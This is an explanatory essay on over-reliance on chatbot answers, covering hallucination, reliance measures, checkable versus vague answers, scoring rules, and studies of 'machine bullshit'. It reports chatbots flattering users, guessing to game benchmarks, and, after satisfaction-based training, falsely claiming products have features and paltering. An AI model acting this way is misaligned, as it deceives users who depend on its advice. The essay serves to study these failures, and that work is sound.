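# Over-reliance on AI advice and answers that cannot be checked

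## What people ask chatbots and what over-reliance means

Over-reliance on AI advice means acting on an AI system's answer when the answer is wrong or the question is beyond what the system can do. Researchers studied the problem for decades in cockpits and control rooms, and it now concerns anyone who asks a chatbot a question. In their review *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that people increasingly trust AI systems with consequential decisions about health, education and private life.

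Suppose three people follow bad advice from a chatbot. A man asked about a dull pain under his ribs, a woman asked whether she should apologise to her brother after a quarrel over their mother's house, and a technician asked why a web server would not start after an update. The technician usually finds out within minutes because the server stays down, though a bad fix can also start the server and leave a security hole that nobody notices for months. The man may never find out. If the pain passes by itself, he will probably credit the advice, and if it was an early sign of something serious, he will learn of the error late. The woman has no correct answer to check the advice against. If she apologises and her brother stays cold, the advice may have been poor, or it may have been good but badly timed, and she cannot go back and try the other course. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a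 study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. During training, the model processes a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To answer a question, the model treats the question as the start of a text, computes probabilities for the next word, selects a word, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Many chatbots can also search the web and add the results to the text the model continues, but they still produce the answer word by word.

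A model fitted in this way learns spelling and grammar very well because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday does not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three plausible but incorrect titles. Researchers call such output hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

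Kalai and colleagues show why errors of this sort would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and sort it by a simple rule: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The share of errors in what the model writes then has a lower bound:

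error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − (miscalibration)

The last two terms are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and when the model's probabilities fit the training text overall. Birthdays meet the first condition, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A rule of thumb from a related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

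Such a model continues text and does not yet behave like an adviser, so companies train it further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score candidate answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their scores, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but the method also passes on the raters' tastes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists as one source of false output. This preference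 contributes to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Raters can, with some effort, test an answer about a server by running the fix, but when they judge an answer about a family quarrel, they have little to go on except how it reads.

Standard tests also encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than a model gets for admitting it doesn't know. Developers who tune a model for high scores therefore tune it to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of this argument, that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

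Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain, though it concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%. These positions are probably closer than they sound. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements but would help nobody, so the practical question is how often a model abstains when it should.

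Readers have difficulty telling sound sentences from invented ones because a chatbot produces both by the same process and in the same style. It states a date that appeared in none of its training documents in the same assured tone as one that appeared in a thousand. The two do differ somewhat inside the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. But according to Ibrahim and colleagues, current models cannot reliably express this uncertainty in their answers, and users come to mistake polished writing for reliable information.

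### Reliance, trust and dependence

The terms for how people treat such answers predate chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation in general. By misuse they meant over-reliance, which leads people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the machine, and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

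Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation* illustrates misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review's example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, and most later work follows their distinction. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's answer. Trust makes reliance more likely, but time pressure, effort and self-confidence also affect it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who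 distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best available choice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a weak way to predict who will act on a bad answer.

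Some definitions of over-reliance are broader than others. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define it narrowly as "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations". Ibrahim and colleagues also include cases where a person hands a decision to the system when it is undesirable to do so. The broader definition matters for the woman with the quarrel because, even if nobody can show that the answer she got was incorrect, one can still ask whether a program given only one side of the story should have settled the matter. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting advice that would have helped.

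Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern that takes longer to form, in which a person substitutes the system's processing for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Someone may follow one bad answer and never ask again, while someone else may consult a chatbot before every decision and get mostly sound advice. Ibrahim and colleagues do not regard every lost skill as a harm. Slower mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are so reliable, but an LLM is less reliable and affects broader abilities, including the ability to judge its answers.

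Ibrahim and colleagues group the causes of over-reliance by where they arise. In the model, they name human-like language, sycophancy and expressions of certainty. Follow-up questions and expressions of empathy lead users to believe that a program is competent and well-meaning, while citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone make its answers resemble an expert's.

How readily people accept an answer also depends on the interface, including its explanations, its layout, whether it shows how likely the answer is to be correct, and whether it adds friction, such as an extra click or a warning before the user proceeds. A page that presents every reply in the same way, with nothing to slow the reader down, gives the impression that checking is unnecessary.

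People over-rely on chatbots partly because of their own limited cognitive capacity, past experience and cognitive biases. Checking an answer takes time and attention, and people who are short of either tend to accept what they are given. Past experience can also mislead, because people find it hard to predict from a model's successes in one field where it will fail in another. Someone who has received excellent help with a spreadsheet may expect equally good help with a rash.

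The list gives plausible causes, but Ibrahim and colleagues do not rank them by size. They concede that evidence of harm from over-reliance on LLMs is still largely isolated cases, partly, they say, because there are few good ways to measure it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

How often people agree with an AI system is weak evidence of how much they rely on it, because they may have held the same view beforehand. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again. The researchers exclude cases in which the advice matched the first decision, because they can't tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They calculate two measures from the remaining cases.

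Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the correct answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their initial answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

Suppose a technician diagnoses a long series of faults, each with two possible causes, and an AI advises her on each one. In 40 cases her first diagnosis is wrong and the advice is right. She switches in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75, and she under-relies in the other 10. In another 20 cases her first diagnosis is right and the advice is wrong. She keeps her diagnosis in 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40, and she over-relies in the other 12.

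Her final answer is right in 38 of these 60 disagreements. She would have been right 20 times if she had ignored the advice and 40 times if she had always followed it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only when the person and system together do better than either would alone. The advice helped her a good deal, but she falls just short of that standard, assuming she keeps her answer whenever the advice agrees with it.

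In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong for half of them. Participants who saw the advice without explanation scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance. They rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. People evidently do not automatically over-rely on machine advice, though this system gave only a verdict, without the fluent argument that a chatbot supplies. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which used a similar but possibly not identical measure, participants overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them.

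The two measures have to be kept separate because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more willing to accept correct advice but less able to resist incorrect advice. The gain and the loss could have cancelled out if they had been averaged into one score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on which measures to use.

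This method of measuring over-reliance is even harder to apply to chatbots, because it needs a first decision, a separate piece of advice and a known correct answer. A conversation may run for twenty turns and shape the question as well as the reply. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what to record when a user accepts a model's argument but rejects its recommendation. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting errors. Liu and colleagues had 77 people solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible misinformation, then looked for that misinformation in the finished work. Those who over-relied most tended to skip the task description and copy whole passages. Some had doubts and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the false statement. But the researchers had chosen tasks with clear, measurable outcomes.

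For questions without an answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether the user reached the goal and how the user fared, if necessary days or weeks later. This would allow a study of the family quarrel, but it would also count the man with the pain under his ribs as a success if he followed bad advice and got better anyway.

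## What makes an answer checkable

Researchers may be unable to score an answer because the question has no answer key, as with the family quarrel, or because the answer is too vague for any key to contradict. The second problem can arise even when the facts are definite. If a chatbot tells the technician that something in her system is out of balance, she will probably find the particular fault in her server, but nothing she finds will show that the reply was wrong.

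An answer is checkable when the user can say what observation or source would show it to be wrong. It also helps to ask what the user would do differently if the answer were true. Suppose a chatbot tells a technician that an update changed the server's port number, which identifies the channel on which a program receives network traffic. She can check the configuration file and, if the number has changed, change it back. If the chatbot says only that "something is out of balance," she doesn't know what to check or what to fix.

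An answer can pass one test and fail the other. It is easy to check whether the version number of the server software is odd, but no repair depends on it. The woman might read that her brother is secretly waiting for her to apologise. That would give her a reason to call him, but it is hard to say what would show it to be wrong. If he is cold on the phone, he may be hiding his relief, and if he hangs up, he may have wanted a better apology. Such answers deserve the most suspicion, because people act on them and no result counts against them.

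Small changes of wording can make an answer checkable. "The pain will pass" can't be refuted, since the pain could always pass later, but adding "by Friday" sets a date for checking it. "Apologise to him" is neither true nor false, but it usually rests on a prediction that can be checked, such as that he will reply if she writes to him. Knowing what would refute an answer is easier than carrying out the check. If the chatbot suggests gallstones, the man may know that a scan could rule them out, but he needs a doctor to arrange one. Some people will act on the answer unchecked because the check is too much trouble.

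### Vagueness and what resembles it

A vague answer fits so many possible situations that it rules out little or nothing. Several other kinds of answer look similar but affect checking differently. The table gives an example of each kind in reply to the question "Why won't the server start?"

| Kind of answer | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Something is out of balance." | Nothing |
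| Ambiguous | "The port is blocked." | A look at the firewall or at the cable socket, depending on which "port" is meant |
| Metaphorical | "Two programs are fighting over the same door." | A list showing that no other program uses the port |
| Hedged | "The update may have changed a file permission." | Strictly, almost nothing, though an unchanged permission would dispose of the suggestion |
| Calibrated uncertainty | "There is a 70% chance that the certificate has expired." | A long record in which such answers are right much more or less than 70% of the time |
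| Abstention | "I cannot tell without the error log." | Nothing about the server, since it makes no claim about the cause |

An ambiguous answer has a few distinct meanings, each of which may be precise, and asking the chatbot usually settles which one applies. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets a reply about cellphones. They do not count such cases as errors because the mistake cannot be seen from the question and reply alone. Metaphors can be precise too. The door metaphor is clear to anyone who knows that two programs cannot normally share a port. "Out of balance" is a metaphor that the technician cannot translate into any literal claim about her server.

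Hedges weaken a claim, whether or not the writer has real doubts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "weasel words" for vague qualifiers that let a speaker avoid a firm statement. In one of its examples, GPT-4o-mini writes that studies suggest a product may help in some cases. A customer who got no benefit from the product has no grounds to call that claim false.

A model can be calibrated without hedging its answers. In the preprint *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it states every answer flatly, a user who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time without warning. A model that adds "may" to every sentence has the opposite fault, since the user cannot tell which sentences to doubt.

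If the AI abstains, the technician knows that she has to look elsewhere. She learns just as little about the server from a vague answer, but she may think it gives her a diagnosis.

### Answers that comfort without informing

Suppose the woman asks whether she should apologise, and the chatbot replies that an old house keeps every voice ever raised in it and waits for the one that comes back softly. She may find this consoling, and it may remind her of an evening when her brother made her laugh in their mother's kitchen. If that memory settles the matter for her, the reply was useful, but it contained no information about her brother or about what an apology would achieve. It would have suited her equally well if she had been the one who was wronged. Her decision came from her own memory. A coin toss can help in the same way when someone notices, as the coin lands, which side they were hoping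 for.

A user who wants comfort or a prompt for reflection loses nothing when an answer cannot be checked. The philosopher Fisher (2024) argues that a model's outputs can be judged true or false when they respond to a request for facts, and that people who ask for fiction neither want nor expect reliable information. Problems arise when someone asks a question in order to make a decision and gets a poem in reply. If a woman reads the poem and believes that the chatbot advised her to wait, she is relying on advice it never gave.

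### How much an answer rules out

Information theory offers a measure of how much a statement rules out:

content in bits = −log₂(probability that the statement is true)

The probability here is the one the listener would have given the statement before hearing it, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose a server fault has eight equally likely causes, including a full disk, a wrong port number and an expired certificate (the file a server uses to prove its identity). "Something is out of balance" is true whatever the cause, so its probability is 1 and its content is −log₂(1) = 0 bits. "It is the certificate or the disk" is true for two of the eight causes, so it carries −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. "It is the certificate" is true for only one, so it carries −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, which is enough to identify the cause.

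A reply that explains all eight causes at length and in technical vocabulary still carries 0 bits about which of them stopped this server. It may help a beginner, though. If she had thought there were 64 equally likely causes, a reply that narrowed them to eight would give her log₂(64/8) = 3 bits. The amount of information in a reply therefore depends on what the listener already knows.

A coarse answer can still give a fair amount of information. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a birthday. If all dates are equally likely, the exact date gives about 8.5 bits of information and the season about 2. "Sometime in autumn" rules out three quarters of the year, and a birth certificate could show that it is wrong.

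Calibrated uncertainty carries information as well. If an adviser gives the certificate a 70% chance and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining seven causes, the technician's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(7/0.3) ≈ 1.7 bits

She has gained about 1.3 bits of information, provided the 70% is well founded, and she knows where to look first. "It may be the certificate", taken literally, is true in all eight cases and so gives her no information, although most listeners will take it as a hint.

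High content does not make an answer good. "It is the certificate" carries 3 bits whether or not it is true, and a far-fetched cause with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 would carry 10 bits. The odd version number carries about 1 bit and is useless, so the user still has to ask what she would do differently. Nobody could list the brother's possible states of mind in the quarrel and give each a probability, so in that case the formula is only a reminder to ask what the reply rules out.

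The server example also shows why vagueness is tempting. Without further evidence, an adviser who names one cause is right one time in eight, one who names two is right one time in four, and one who names none is never wrong. Each doubling of the chance of being right removes one bit of information from the answer. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, they had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. The rankings supported an additive model, in which an estimate can make up for being less accurate by being more informative. They suggested that the same trade-off applies to prediction and diagnosis.

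If someone asks who will win the Republican nomination, "Trump" is a more informative guess than "Trump or DeSantis" but less likely to be accurate. People who want to be helpful may therefore have good reason to risk a narrow answer. Mandelkern and a co-author use this example to dispute the common view that people whose guesses are too narrow must be overconfident.

How narrow an answer should be depends partly on its use. *Precision and accuracy of judgmental estimation* argues that anyone evaluating estimates should consider the exchange between the people who produce them and the people who use them to make decisions. A technician who can test two possible causes in a minute loses little if the answer names both, but she will want a single cause if each test interrupts service for an hour.

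People who know little do not always give vague answers. Respondents in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but those who knew little often gave answers they had too little confidence in, because coarser ones would have been uninformative. Where they had a "don't know" option, they could avoid both kinds of answer.

### When vagueness pays better than admitting ignorance

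To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose to state a price for errors in the question itself. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, a model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With 60% confidence, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and it should abstain. No single threshold suits every question. In the 2026 version of their argument, Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym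 does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

They tested the idea on GPT-5 and three other leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. To guard against invented answers, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This precaution lowered GPT-5's plain accuracy score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the questions stated the equivalent of a one-point penalty for errors, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

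Those questions had definite answers, so a grader could tell right from wrong. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstain) "deliberately simple" and acknowledge that vague claims make hallucination hard to define. Questions about health or family can lead to a fourth kind of reply, one too vague for a grader to mark wrong.

The scoring rule extends easily to this case. Suppose a grader gives a vague reply full marks with probability v and otherwise gives it zero, but never a penalty. The vague reply then has an expected score of v, so it beats abstention whenever v is above zero. A specific answer also has to beat it, which requires

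(p − t)/(1 − t) > v, or p > t + v(1 − t)

With t = 0.75 and v = 0.3, a specific answer scores best only when the model is more than 82.5% sure. Below that level a vague answer scores best, and abstaining never does. If the grader credits every vague answer, so that v = 1, a specific answer can at most tie with a vague one, even when the model is certain. A larger penalty for errors, meant to encourage admissions of ignorance, encourages more vagueness instead. At t = 0.9, the model must be more than 93% sure for a specific answer to score best.

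We cannot work out from the arithmetic how large v is in practice, but it could be above zero on some existing tests. Four of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. One of the four, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains something made up.

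One remedy is to treat a reply that rules nothing out as an abstention, which sets v to zero and brings the threshold back to t. An explicit "I don't know" would still score no higher than a vague reply, so the vague reply should probably score slightly lower.

Tests that demand an exact answer have the opposite effect. They favour an invented date over "sometime in autumn", which earns nothing because it doesn't match the date in the answer key. Ratings of open-ended answers may well favour vagueness, because the rater has nothing to check them against. The same chatbot could therefore give the technician a falsely precise answer and the woman advice that sounds wise but has little content.

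### Bullshit as indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished the bullshitter, who disregards the truth, from the liar, who recognises its authority but rejects it. Fisher repeats a four-part summary of Frankfurt's account: the bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true, she does not care what her audience believes about the matter, she intends to hide from them that she is bullshitting, and bullshitting is incompatible with lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town's residents that they make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is so, as long as they think she is sincere. Other philosophers have since offered counterexamples to each of the four conditions.

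Whether an answer can be checked depends on the statement and on what its reader can find out. Frankfurt's test for bullshit concerns how the speaker came to make the statement, so bullshit can be true or precise. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a passage in which Frankfurt explains that the bullshitter deceives people about what he is up to, and may not deceive them about the facts. Someone who invents a birthday without caring whether it is right produces bullshit that anyone with the birth certificate can refute, while a sincere and careful doctor may give a vague answer.

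In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's account to ChatGPT. They argued, as Fisher reports, that "bullshitting" is a better description of what the chatbot does than "lying" or "hallucinating". They distinguished hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention and is therefore the only kind a program without a mind could produce.

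Even soft bullshit requires indifference, though, and indifference looks like a state of mind. A model without beliefs or intentions therefore seems unable to be indifferent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that indifference can simply mean the absence of an attitude, in which case anything without attitudes counts as indifferent. Fisher replies that the same problem then arises for saying something, because on the standard view a speaker says something only if she has the right intentions. Stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but they have not said anything and so cannot be bullshitting.

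Fisher still thinks chatbots can be charged with bullshitting because, unlike the wind, they produce outputs that take the place of a person's contributions to a conversation, as their designers intended. She therefore redefines bullshitting for machines as answering a request for facts with content that could be true or false, without first assessing whether it is true. This definition does not require the machine to have a mind, and it allows that a model with suitable safeguards might not bullshit. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story of the accident. In November it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. It seemed to Fisher that the system had begun to check its outputs. Two replies are weak evidence of this, because a chatbot selects its words partly at random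 and may answer the same question differently within an hour.

Liang and colleagues define a language model's effective intent by the outcomes it prioritises and its effective belief by how it represents reality internally. They reject the view of Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who defined a model's bullshit by its designers' intentions because they held that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues estimate a model's belief from the probability it gives an answer in a multiple-choice question, and their Bullshit Index measures how loosely the model's claims follow those beliefs. This makes indifference to truth measurable, but a critic can still deny that a probability inside a program is a belief in Frankfurt's sense. The index also needs a claim that something is or is not so, which means it can't be applied to a fully vague answer.

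DeVilling places the indifference in the training process and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". On this view, a process produces bullshit if it rewards statements for seeming convincing, whether or not they are accurate. DeVilling also claims that the human preferences used in RLHF do not encode truth at all. That claim is too strong, because there is evidence that RLHF has reduced common misconceptions, and tests with answer keys reward correct answers.

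Users can check an answer without settling this dispute, but it affects how they should read a hedge. When a careful doctor says "possibly", the patient can usually infer that the doctor has some doubt. A chatbot's "possibly" may reflect a low probability inside the model, or it may just be wording that raters liked, and the user cannot tell which.

### Answers that escape the reliance measures

The two reliance measures exclude answers that are neither right nor wrong. The technician who scored 0.40 on relative self-reliance kept 8 of 20 correct diagnoses against wrong advice. If the developers retrain the system so that it replies "something is out of balance" in the 12 cases where it misled her, only 8 cases of wrong advice remain. She resists the advice in all 8, so her score rises to a perfect 1. A study using this measure would report that her over-reliance had disappeared, even though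 she may have acted on the vague replies, for instance by abandoning a correct diagnosis and reinstalling the whole system.

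## Audits of what chatbots say

An audit grades a chatbot's replies directly, so it can catch vague replies that the reliance measures miss. Auditors write a fixed set of questions, put them to one or more chatbots, and have experts or another language model grade each reply against written criteria. No real users take part, so auditors can ask five chatbots about chest pain on the same day without putting anyone at risk.

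An audit shows how often chatbots give bad advice, but not how many people would follow it. The result also depends heavily on the questions. Auditors who pick subjects full of myths will find more errors than those who sample what people usually ask. Questions like the woman's have no answer key, so auditors can at best compare the replies with what people would say, as Myra Cheng and colleagues did in an audit of sycophancy.

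### Four kinds of misleading language

A reply can mislead without containing a false statement. Liang and colleagues, who devised the Bullshit Index, therefore also graded replies for four kinds of language. Empty rhetoric is fluent and persuasive but adds no substance, as when a chatbot writes that a red car combines style, charm and adventure. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". Paltering is misleading with statements that are literally true, as when a financial adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. An unverified claim is a confident assertion without evidence, such as that a company's drones have cut delivery times.

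Some of these are easier to check than others. A customer could check a claim about drone delivery times by timing the deliveries. Empty rhetoric contains no claim to check. A paltering reply misleads with statements that are all true, so the user has to work out what it omits.

To count the four kinds of misleading language, Liang and colleagues wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 assistant roles, most of which involve recommending something or giving expert guidance. In one, the chatbot has to sell a used car whose engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini praised the car's vibrant colour before mentioning the misfires, which it said might be an easy fix for someone handy. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then labelled each reply with the kinds it contained.

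Having the models reason step by step before replying did not make their replies more candid, and in GPT-4o-mini it increased empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Instructions to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased all four kinds, and unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions of political opinion, weasel words were the most common kind, appearing in 36% to 83% of replies, depending on the model. This range is hard to interpret because "many people believe" may be accurate when people disagree.

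### How the Bullshit Index works

To find out how loosely a model's claims follow its beliefs, researchers ask it whether a statement is true and record the probability p that it gives to "yes". They then look at whether its reply to the user presented the statement as true or false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, μ₁ is the average p for statements the model presented as true, μ₀ is the average p for those it presented as false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it presented as true.

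Suppose a sales chatbot answers questions about whether ten televisions have a certain feature. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to five of them and 0.1 to the other five, so σ = 0.4. If it tells customers "yes" for the first five and "no" for the rest, r = (0.9 − 0.1)/0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1 and the index is 0. If it instead says "yes" for nine televisions and "no" for one of the low-probability ones, the average probability among the "yes" answers, μ₁, falls to about 0.54. Then r = (0.54 − 0.1)/0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33, and the index rises to about 0.67.

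A chatbot that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have r = −1 and an index of 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Honest mistakes also give a low index, because the claim matches the belief even though the belief is wrong. A chatbot that answered "yes" for all ten televisions would have no index, because there would be no denials to average.

On a subset of the 2,400 scenarios, Liang and colleagues report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost complete indifference to truth. Both figures are open to some doubt. Every scenario in the subset had instructions that mentioned a drawback, and the researchers compared the model's belief in the drawback with whether its reply disclosed it. If the model believed in nearly all the drawbacks, its beliefs would hardly vary, and the index could be near 1 even for a fairly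 candid model. The correlations printed beside the figures are also ten times too large to produce them, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

### Training for satisfied customers

The shopping experiment is stronger evidence because it compares the same models before and after a change in training. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks which has a particular feature. Only the chatbot has the specifications. For the cheapest product, Liang and colleagues listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or omitted it. They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on the resulting 3,600 scenarios, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

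The table shows how often the replies claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Specification of the cheapest product | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

When the specification had no entry, the correct reply was that the chatbot did not know. Llama-3-8b gave no definite answer in 62.3% of these cases before the training and in 9.7% afterwards. After the training, more than 80% of the replies earned the top satisfaction rating.

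In one scenario, the customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter that matters to people with allergies. Before the training, Llama-3-8b correctly named a $302 vacuum. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 one, saying it "may meet your requirement", although the specification did not give the filter type.

Liang and colleagues found that the models' claims depended less on their beliefs after the training, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The training does not seem to have confused the models about the products.

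### Which replies led to bad purchases

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language lowered the value of the purchase to the buyer, holding the other three constant. Before the training, an unverified claim lowered it by 0.58 on their scale and paltering by 0.49, but the difference between the two was not significant. After the training, paltering lowered it by 0.89 and an unverified claim by 0.53. Weasel words lowered it by 0.15 before the training and had no significant effect afterwards. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect either time.

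This is evidence against the idea that vague answers do the most damage. A buyer told only that a television is captivating still does not know whether it has the feature, and can go by the price or ask again, whereas a false claim that it has the feature gives the buyer a reason to pay for it. Most of the harmful replies in this shop could have been refuted by checking the specification, which the buyer could not see.

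But the result applies poorly to the man with the pain under his ribs. The experiment recorded a single choice among three products and did not measure the harm of lost time. If a soothing but empty reply keeps him at home for a week, the harm comes from the delay. Empty rhetoric also differs somewhat from vagueness. One reply that Liang and colleagues put in this category suggested that two televisions could deliver deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. The customer had asked for an OLED screen, a type known for these qualities, and might well have taken the reply as a yes. It is also unclear who the buyers were. The paper refers to evaluators' decisions but describes no recruited shoppers, so a model may have played the customer.

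People hardly agree on how to apply these labels. Liang and colleagues had 1,200 people judge 30 replies, with ten people judging each reply for each kind of language. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The judge model matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the raters barely agreed with each other. In a follow-up, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their own view, and they agreed with it 89% to 96% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them.

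The jump from 20.9% to 84.5% depends less on these labels, because the judge model only had to check whether a reply claimed that the product had the feature, which is much easier. But the retrained models are far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots, and companies do not train for immediate satisfaction alone. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can teach a model to stop admitting ignorance, but not how far this has happened in the chatbots people use.

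### Health questions with expert graders

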